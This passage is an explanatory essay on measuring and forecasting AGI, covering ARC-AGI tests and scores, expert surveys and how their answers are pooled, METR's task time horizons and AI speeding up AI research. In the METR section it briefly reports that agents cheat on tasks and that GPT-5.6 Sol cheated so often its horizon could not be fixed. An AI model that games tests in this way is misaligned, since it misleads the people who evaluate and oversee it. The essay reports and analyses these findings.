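Chollet published a test with his definition, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 squares by 30, in which a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solvers need only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format, but each puzzle combines several rules or steps. People need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

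Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on the number of moves. If a fairly efficient human needed *h* moves to finish a level at first sight and the AI system needed *a*, the system earns (*h* ÷ *a*)² for that level, with a small allowance for beating the human. A system that takes 20 moves where the human took 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matched the human on the first level and finished no others would score almost 7%, so scores below 1% in March meant that the models made almost no progress.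 The foundation reports that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all.

| Date | System | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | – |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | – |
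| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four leading models | – | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |
| December 2026 | Winners of the ARC Prize competition | 91.25% | 72.56% |

The score for o3 comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the other two 2025 scores come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the foundation's figures for November. Faisal (2026) reports the competition results in *ARC Prize 2026*. Entrants had to work offline with limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of large commercial models. The year before, the winning entry on version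 2 scored 24.03%.

### Efficient learning or good preparation

A score of 100% could mean that a system learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, or that its developers have trained it so much on similar games that these are no longer unfamiliar.

The foundation thinks preparation affected results on versions 1 and 2. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers by computer, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, few puzzles in the real test will be very different from something in the training data. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that during a test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC uses those codes, but the instructions mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test, so the model had clearly learned from ARC material.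 The foundation leaves open whether Google set out to beat the test or the model picked up the puzzles from the internet, where they have been for years.

A modest score on version 2 may not need much learning either. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules using hand-made pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. The third-placed entry in the 2025 competition solved about the same share of the private set.

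For version 3, the foundation made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and different from them. That limits what a developer can gain from studying the public set, but a company can still invent thousands of its own games for training. The score of OpenAI's best model on the standard setup rose from 0.2% in March to 62.7% in September. Without knowing what the company trained GPT-6 Astra on, outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from better learning in general.

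In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) treats this difference as a reason to discount the higher score. A harness is the software around a model, and some harnesses do effectively contain solutions to particular tasks. In early tests, one made for a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. But the adapter for Astra, as ARC Prize describes it, only helps the model keep track of its own thinking, which human players do without help. The higher score therefore seems fairer for comparing the model with people, while the lower score better shows how the model copes when it has to decide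 for itself what to remember.

Entries in the ARC Prize competition are weaker evidence of general learning because their designers built them for this test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without training on the test games. Its agents try a few moves at a time and record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. This looks a lot like learning, but the researcher supplied the method, and Frieder credits the result to many separate design choices.

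Even a legitimate score of 100% would cover only part of Chollet's definition. The score counts moves and ignores computation, so a model can think for as long as its owner will pay. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while most people who solve a game do so within minutes. The score also leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice used to train the model, which Chollet's measure includes in its denominator. The result does show that the model can work out the rules of a new game in very few moves. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer moves than the median person who took the test.

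That is more than Chollet's team seemed to expect in the spring. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, dated April 2026, accepts that reasoning models have some real ability to solve new problems. But it argues that this ability still depends on having enough knowledge of the domain and on answers that a computer can check exactly, whereas human reasoning does not depend on specialised knowledge in this way. The games were supposed to require no such knowledge, so GPT-6 Astra's success counts against the claim about knowledge unless OpenAI trained it on many similar games. The success does not count against the claim about checking, because a game makes it clear when the player has won. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and thinks the key unknown is how robust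 the ability is outside such tests.

In September the foundation again defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and wrote that its tests must advance as AI does. Case and Danger describe the planned fourth version as a test of open-ended innovation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tasks the foundation looks for as "easy for humans, hard for AI". This implies a stopping point, when nobody can find any more such tasks and the gap has therefore closed, though critics may suspect that the goal will always move.

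### One capacity or many

Anyone who gives intelligence a single score assumes that it is one thing. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) use the term *realists* for people who think intelligence is one universal capacity that animals, people and machines have in different amounts. *Pluralists* think there are many capacities, each suited to a particular kind of creature and setting, with no common scale.

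A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction of every stretch it has walked. This works very well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where an animal does better to remember landmarks. A realist would say that both animals have approximate solutions to the same problem of finding a route. A pluralist would reply that only an outside observer sees one problem there. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism has a drawback, because if every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes between them.

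Realists and pluralists draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about AI. When larger models improve at many tasks together, realists conclude that a general ability is growing, and they expect more scale or better engineering to remove the remaining failures. Pluralists think developers are just getting better at the tasks they chose to measure. Melanie Mitchell, whom Oldenburg and colleagues count as a pluralist, has cited the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was getting closer to the moon.

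Many researchers fall somewhere in between. Oldenburg and colleagues use ARC-AGI as an example of a realist test because it combines many tasks in one score. But Chollet explicitly rejects a universal scale and claims only that one can compare systems over the range of things people do. This weaker claim is enough for most discussions of AGI.

A realist can reasonably plot one line of progress and ask when it will cross the human level. A pluralist would expect a different date for each ability, and can date AGI only by listing the abilities it requires and estimating when the last of them will arrive. Say a definition requires ten abilities, each with an 80% chance of reaching the human level by 2035. If a single underlying capacity drives them all, they will tend to arrive together, and the chance of having all ten by then is close to 80%. If they develop independently, the chance is 0.8^10,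 or about 11%.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the best evidence for something like a general capacity. Machines' abilities have been much less even, as GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory storage showed. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a machine with superhuman scores in some abilities will soon have the others.

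## What experts forecast, and why their numbers differ

Published dates for AGI range from September 2026, when OpenAI's president suggested it might already have arrived, to the middle of the twenty-second century. The latest dates come from surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, run by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) pooled the answers of the 2,778 people who responded in October 2023 and obtained a 50% chance of HLMI (machines that beat people at every task) by 2047 and of full automation of labour (the same condition, put in terms of occupations) by 2116. The corresponding dates from the 2022 survey were 2060 and 2164 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the 2023 answers differently and got 2073 for the two events combined.

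The most recent large set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its expert panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Company leaders and the people who write detailed AI scenarios mostly give earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publish probabilities for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

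Some of these forecasters give other points on their curves instead of the 25% and 75% years, and the brackets mark where they do.

| Who | When asked | Event | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 738 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Summer 2022 | HLMI | – | 2060 | – |
| The same survey | Summer 2022 | Full automation of labour | – | 2164 | – |
| 2,778 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2031 (20%) | 2047 | 2110 (80%) |
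| The same survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2051 (20%) | 2116 | 2843 (80%) |
| The same survey, pooled by Adamczewski | October 2023 | Both events combined | 2048 (20%) | 2073 | 2103 (80%) |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 (10%) | – | 2195 (90%) |
| Lifland | January 2026 | Superintelligence | 2028 (10%) | – | 2165 (90%) |
| Panel experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
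| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | – | 2047 | – |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the full cognitive range of the human brain | No probabilities: 2028–2029 | | |

### What company leaders mean by their dates

Hassabis has repeatedly brought his date forward. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years and that computing power was the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford, he said three to five years, give or take one. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years. The far end of his range thus moved from 2031 to 2029 in four months. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, though Hunt notes that it is unclear which technical advance changed his mind.

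Hassabis gives an early date for AGI even though he sets a high standard for it. He wants AGI to be capable of original thought, and in February he proposed what he calls the Einstein test, which 程 (2026) describes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Developers would give a system only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and see whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a machine that does nearly all non-physical professional work better than a strong professional. That standard is easier in this respect, because a system could meet it and still fail to produce relativity. Hassabis's date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's for an event that is arguably harder, so the two sides disagree about what will happen.

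Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the term much more loosely when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and adding that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in its contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A headline the same day was blunter: *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody could show Brockman's statement to be wrong, so it has little value as a forecast or as a report that AGI has arrived.

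Even a careful forecaster's headline year may not be a median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI surpasses people in 2027, and many readers took this to be the expected date. The group later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2027, then 11%, 10%, 8%, 6% and 5% in the following five years, and spread the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year would be 2027, but the total wouldn't pass 50% until 2032. A headline year also leaves out the chance of much later dates. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland, both known for expecting very fast progress, each gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would take until the second half of the next century or longer.

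### One question, two wordings

AI Impacts asked some researchers, chosen at random, about HLMI and others about full automation of labour. The 69-year gap between the two forecast dates therefore can't be due to optimists answering one question and pessimists the other. This makes its surveys unusually good evidence about the effect of wording.

AI Impacts also split each group in half. It asked one half for years: in how many years will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI? It asked the other half for probabilities: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? A person with settled beliefs should give matching answers to both. But Adamczewski shows how far apart the typical answers were:

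| Chance of HLMI | Median answer when asked for a year | When asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

The median researcher put a 50% chance of AGI at about 2043 when asked for a year and about 2063 when asked for a probability. The wording shifted answers about full automation in the same direction. Researchers asked for a year typically said it would take 40 years to reach a 10% chance, while those asked for a probability typically gave a 10% chance within 50 years. Adamczewski found the same pattern for particular jobs, such as selling in a shop, so it isn't limited to AGI.

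Perhaps people who have never worked out a date give a low probability to any year they are asked about, because they have no reason to pick that year, but choose a fairly near one when they have to name it themselves. Whatever the cause, neither wording is neutral. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that the wording affects the answers and says the group keeps all the wordings in each survey so that it can compare results over time. The published 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups, which differ by about two decades.

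### From thousands of answers to one curve

Each researcher gave only three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. To pool the answers, analysts must first fit a curve to each person's points. Grace and colleagues used a curve called a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not all three. Sometimes the mismatch was large. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through every point, which is better practice but hardly changed the overall result.

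The method of combining the curves matters much more. Averaging the years fails badly because a few people wrote enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, compared with a median of 20. Grace and colleagues instead averaged, for each calendar year, everyone's probability that the event would have happened by then. Adamczewski took the median of those probabilities.

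Suppose five researchers give the chance of full automation by 2040 as 0%, 0%, 1%, 2% and 90%. The mean is about 19% and the median is 1%. One confident person can raise the mean in the early years, and a few firm sceptics can hold it down in later centuries. This is why the mean forecast for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843, although most of the fitted curves are close to certainty by 2500. The median doesn't reflect either minority, so it gives a narrower range of dates and makes the group look more certain than it is.

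Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one pools years or probabilities. He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person's estimate is ten times lower, at 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric method gives 1.0%. But the geometric method fails when anyone is completely certain, because a single 0% makes the pooled answer 0%, and many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100% in any given year.

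His other large change was to combine the HLMI and full-automation answers. Since the two conditions are nearly identical, he saw no good reason to present two headline dates, and he found that people had quoted the earlier one far more often. This seems right. Someone who cites only 2047 has picked the earlier of two answers to almost the same question, and someone who cites only 2116 has done the reverse. (Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method puts the second date at 2110, so even that figure depends slightly on who does the calculation.)

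None of the pooled dates show how much the researchers disagree. Adamczewski estimates that a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The expert panel was similarly divided in 2025 when the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. (OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems about a year later.) When opinions are this far apart, a change in the pooled date may be weak evidence of what any particular expert believes.

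### What the panel's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute summarised its 2026 result as a median forecast that AGI will arrive by 2050. The panellists gave their dates on the assumption that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert put the probability of that at 80%.

To find the date by which AGI is as likely as not, one has to put the missing 20% back:

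P(AGI by year *t*) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year *t*, if it comes before 2100)

The left side is 50% when the second probability on the right is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put that second probability at 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between them, a straight line gives roughly 2057. By the same calculation, the experts' forecasts imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are only illustrative, because group medians do not combine exactly when the panellist with the middle probability is not the one with the middle date. But the calculation clearly moves the experts' 50% date later, and it would do the same to the superforecasters' 2047, since they gave the same 80%.

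The panellists were also predicting one another's opinions. No referee can test a system in every non-physical occupation, but the institute can eventually count votes to check who was right. However, the forecast now covers both the arrival of AGI and its recognition, which could come much later. A strict panellist could hold out for years over a single occupation. A majority might also vote yes before anybody has tested the less common occupations. A delay seems more likely to me than a premature yes, given how many people rejected the claim by Chen and colleagues that AGI already exists, but the published forecasts can't show which will happen.

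A similar question in the panel's first survey, in 2025, caused confusion. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability, since a panellist who was sure that rapid progress would not happen might still expect 23% of colleagues to think it had. The institute corrected its report. The 2026 question avoids this mistake by asking directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

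Critics also complained that even the "slow" description assumed a lot, including AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. No option described less progress. A co-author of the report correctly replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, but a panellist who reads that description under the label "slow" may come to see it as the minimum.

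### Who answers, and when

In 2023 AI Impacts sent its survey to 18,459 working email addresses, offering $50 for taking part, and 15% of the people contacted replied. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average person contacted. To check whether the sample was representative, the group looked up details of many people who had not replied. This check can detect a shortage of senior researchers, but not whether people who think AGI is a fantasy were less likely to reply. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

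Who is invited probably matters more. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders gave their own median dates for AGI, and the middle half of the answers fell between about 2032 and 2037. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety, so a narrow range in such a group is weak evidence that the date is well understood. Where people work seems to matter too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical than people at the leading AI companies that AI would improve itself explosively. Company researchers are worth listening to because they see unreleased systems, but they also have careers and often money invested in the technology, which is a reason for caution.

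Still, insiders' enthusiasm can't explain every early date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030. The superforecasters, whose track records come from predicting geopolitical events, said 2028, and members of the public said 2037.

The date of a survey also matters, because opinion has changed quickly. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the AI Impacts median forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Some of this shift may reflect a change in who took part, since the later survey drew on more conferences, but ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys. The 2023 respondents answered three years ago, before they had seen reasoning systems or capable agents, so their answers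 are better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of what researchers think today.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasts also differ because they refer to different stages of AI's development and adoption. Suppose a laboratory has a system in 2032 that can do everything an accountant does at a desk, but at ten times the cost. In 2034 the laboratory sells it for five times an accountant's pay, which is cheap enough to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. In 2036 it becomes cheaper than an accountant, as HLMI requires. The law first allows it to sign off accounts in 2040, and most firms have reorganised around it by 2048. Someone could reasonably give any of these years as the date when AI replaced accountants.

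The HLMI question refers to the third of these dates and excludes adoption. The panel's definition requires a product that customers can buy, so a system that a company keeps for its own use would not count, however capable it was. Neither covers how many people use the system or what happens to their jobs.

Large social effects could also come before AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast where AI's impact by 2040 will fall on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of human beings at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, although the experts' forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Most of them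 evidently expect systems short of AGI to change society a great deal.

They also expect a long interval between impressive technical results and AGI. The median expert's date for reliable eight-hour software tasks is 2030, twenty years before the conditional median for AGI. This gap makes sense if programming is unusually easy to automate, or if the last few occupations take much longer to automate than the first. A forecaster who thinks AI that can program will soon automate AI research, and that this will quickly solve everything else, would expect a much shorter interval.

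In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about that kind of acceleration. Assuming HLMI exists, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technology would start to improve dramatically faster (for example, by a factor of ten) within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the figures were 10% and 60%. Hassabis expects faster change. At Stanford he described it as ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, which would fit a century of change into a decade.

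AGI could also arrive later because people choose to slow its development. AI Impacts told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so its dates don't account for governments or companies deliberately holding AI back. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. If governments did what those researchers want, AGI could arrive decades after the forecast dates even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

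## The view that current methods will reach AGI within a few years

Many people who give the earliest dates for AGI think developers already have the methods to build it. They argue that several ways of improving language models still work, and that AI has begun to speed up the research behind them. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a well-known version of this case in March 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he looks back at the four drivers of progress he had expected to keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and the software that turns models into agents. Some companies plan on a similar schedule. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

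### The four drivers

Progress came first from larger training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error at predicting text falls by about 11% each time developers train it with ten times as much computing power, provided that the model and its training data grow too. The pattern held over such a wide range that companies could estimate a larger model's error before paying to train it. But a second 11% reduction takes a hundred times the original computing power, and the pattern doesn't predict which new tasks the better model will be able to do.

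Spending on reinforcement learning grew quickly because it started small. If a company spends $99 million on pre-training a model and $1 million on reinforcement learning, it can spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning and raise the total bill by only 9%. Another tenfold increase roughly doubles the original bill, and the one after that makes it 11 times as large. These rising costs are a reason to expect growth to slow somewhat later. The method has also worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

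The third driver is letting a trained model compute for longer, either on one chain of thought or on many separate attempts. If a model finds a correct proof in 5% of its attempts and a computer can check proofs, 100 independent attempts give a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of at least one success. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), which is about a century of agent time in total.

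Todd called agents "the next stage of scaling". An agent has to get many steps right in a row, so small gains in reliability matter a great deal. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the job, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, the job succeeds 90% of the time. Good agent software improves on this by running tests and going back to fix mistakes. Epoch AI, a research group, studied contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. (Epoch AI used AI models to estimate those hours.)

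### How METR measures the length of tasks

The main evidence that the four drivers add up to steady progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures it on 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. When an AI agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than that person would.

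To time most of the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

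P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, if *h* is 16 hours and β is 0.85, the agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.1 hours. The curve averages over very different tasks. An agent using GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always solved about a third of the tasks close to that length and never solved another third.

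Progress on this measure has been fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. In May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success, but METR warned that 50% horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours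 if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It puts the doubling time on the original plot at four months.

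### From three hours to a month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To get from 3.1 hours to 167, the horizon has to double log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) = 5.75 times. Starting from May 2026, the date depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's fit to models since 2024 | 17 months | October 2027 |
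| 4 months | The recent rate | 23 months | April 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate for 2019–2025 | 40 months | September 2029 |

METR estimated these rates at 50% success, so applying them to an 80% horizon assumes that the two horizons will keep rising together, as they have so far. A machine that could reliably do a month of software work would not be AGI under most definitions, but it would be important evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments treat agents that can complete weeks-long software projects as a sign that the assumptions behind later AGI dates need revising.

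Errors in the starting point have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic mistake in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster of the two usual rates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of his analysis. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which might distort the trend.

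Extrapolating the trend also requires assuming that each doubling is about as hard as the last. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Models therefore crossed that range unusually easily, some of them in 2024, so the 89-day estimate may overstate the pace of progress. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling, but progress has still been fast. The 50% horizon went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

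The largest assumption is that METR's results carry over to work it does not test. Its tasks have clear instructions and results a computer can score, and they need little background knowledge, so METR compares the times people take on them with those of a new employee or a freelancer. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that nobody has fully specified. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

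People who expect AGI soon can reply that exponential growth closes even large gaps quickly. If the horizon for some kind of work is 100 times shorter than for software, it needs another 6.6 doublings, which take a little over two years at the four-month rate and almost four at the seven-month rate. It would reach a month in 2030 or 2033. But this estimate holds only if the horizon in that field is growing at a similar rate, and there is little data to measure that rate for work a computer can't score.

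### AI that speeds up AI research

The trend could also accelerate. If AI does part of the research that improves AI, better models speed up the research, which leads to still better models. Sarma and colleagues consider this the most relevant early sign of a rapid jump in capability.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate needs outside confirmation. According to an October securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

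Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's own data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

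This is strong evidence that AI now helps AI research, but weaker evidence of how much it helps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Todd's projection also assumes that the remaining three-quarters of the work is as easy to automate as the first quarter, but companies probably automated the easiest work first.

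Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, gives another reason to take the feedback argument seriously. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which was fewer than outsiders had usually guessed. AI researchers might improve algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

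### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a mathematical model of this feedback. It treats research as a loop:

1. People and AI agents write code, and this labour combines with computing power to produce experiments. A shortage of either one limits the number of experiments.
2. "Research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting them, determines how much each experiment contributes.
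3. The discoveries make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can train a better model. Each further discovery takes more effort than the last.
4. The better model writes more of the code and eventually improves on people's research taste, and the loop starts again.

The model uses the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding. In the next stage, AI overtakes the best human researchers, and in the last, AI researchers work towards superintelligence. METR reported in February 2026 that one of its researchers had published a simpler version of the model.

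Whether the last stage is explosive depends on the relative speed of steps 3 and 4. Suppose the first doubling of AI software efficiency takes six months. If the improved AI makes each doubling take 20% less time than the one before, the times are 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on. An endless series of these doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months, so progress would become extremely fast until it reached a physical limit. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and each doubling takes 20% longer, the times are 6, 7.2, 8.64 months and so on, and progress slows down. Nobody has measured the change in doubling times well enough to know which case applies.

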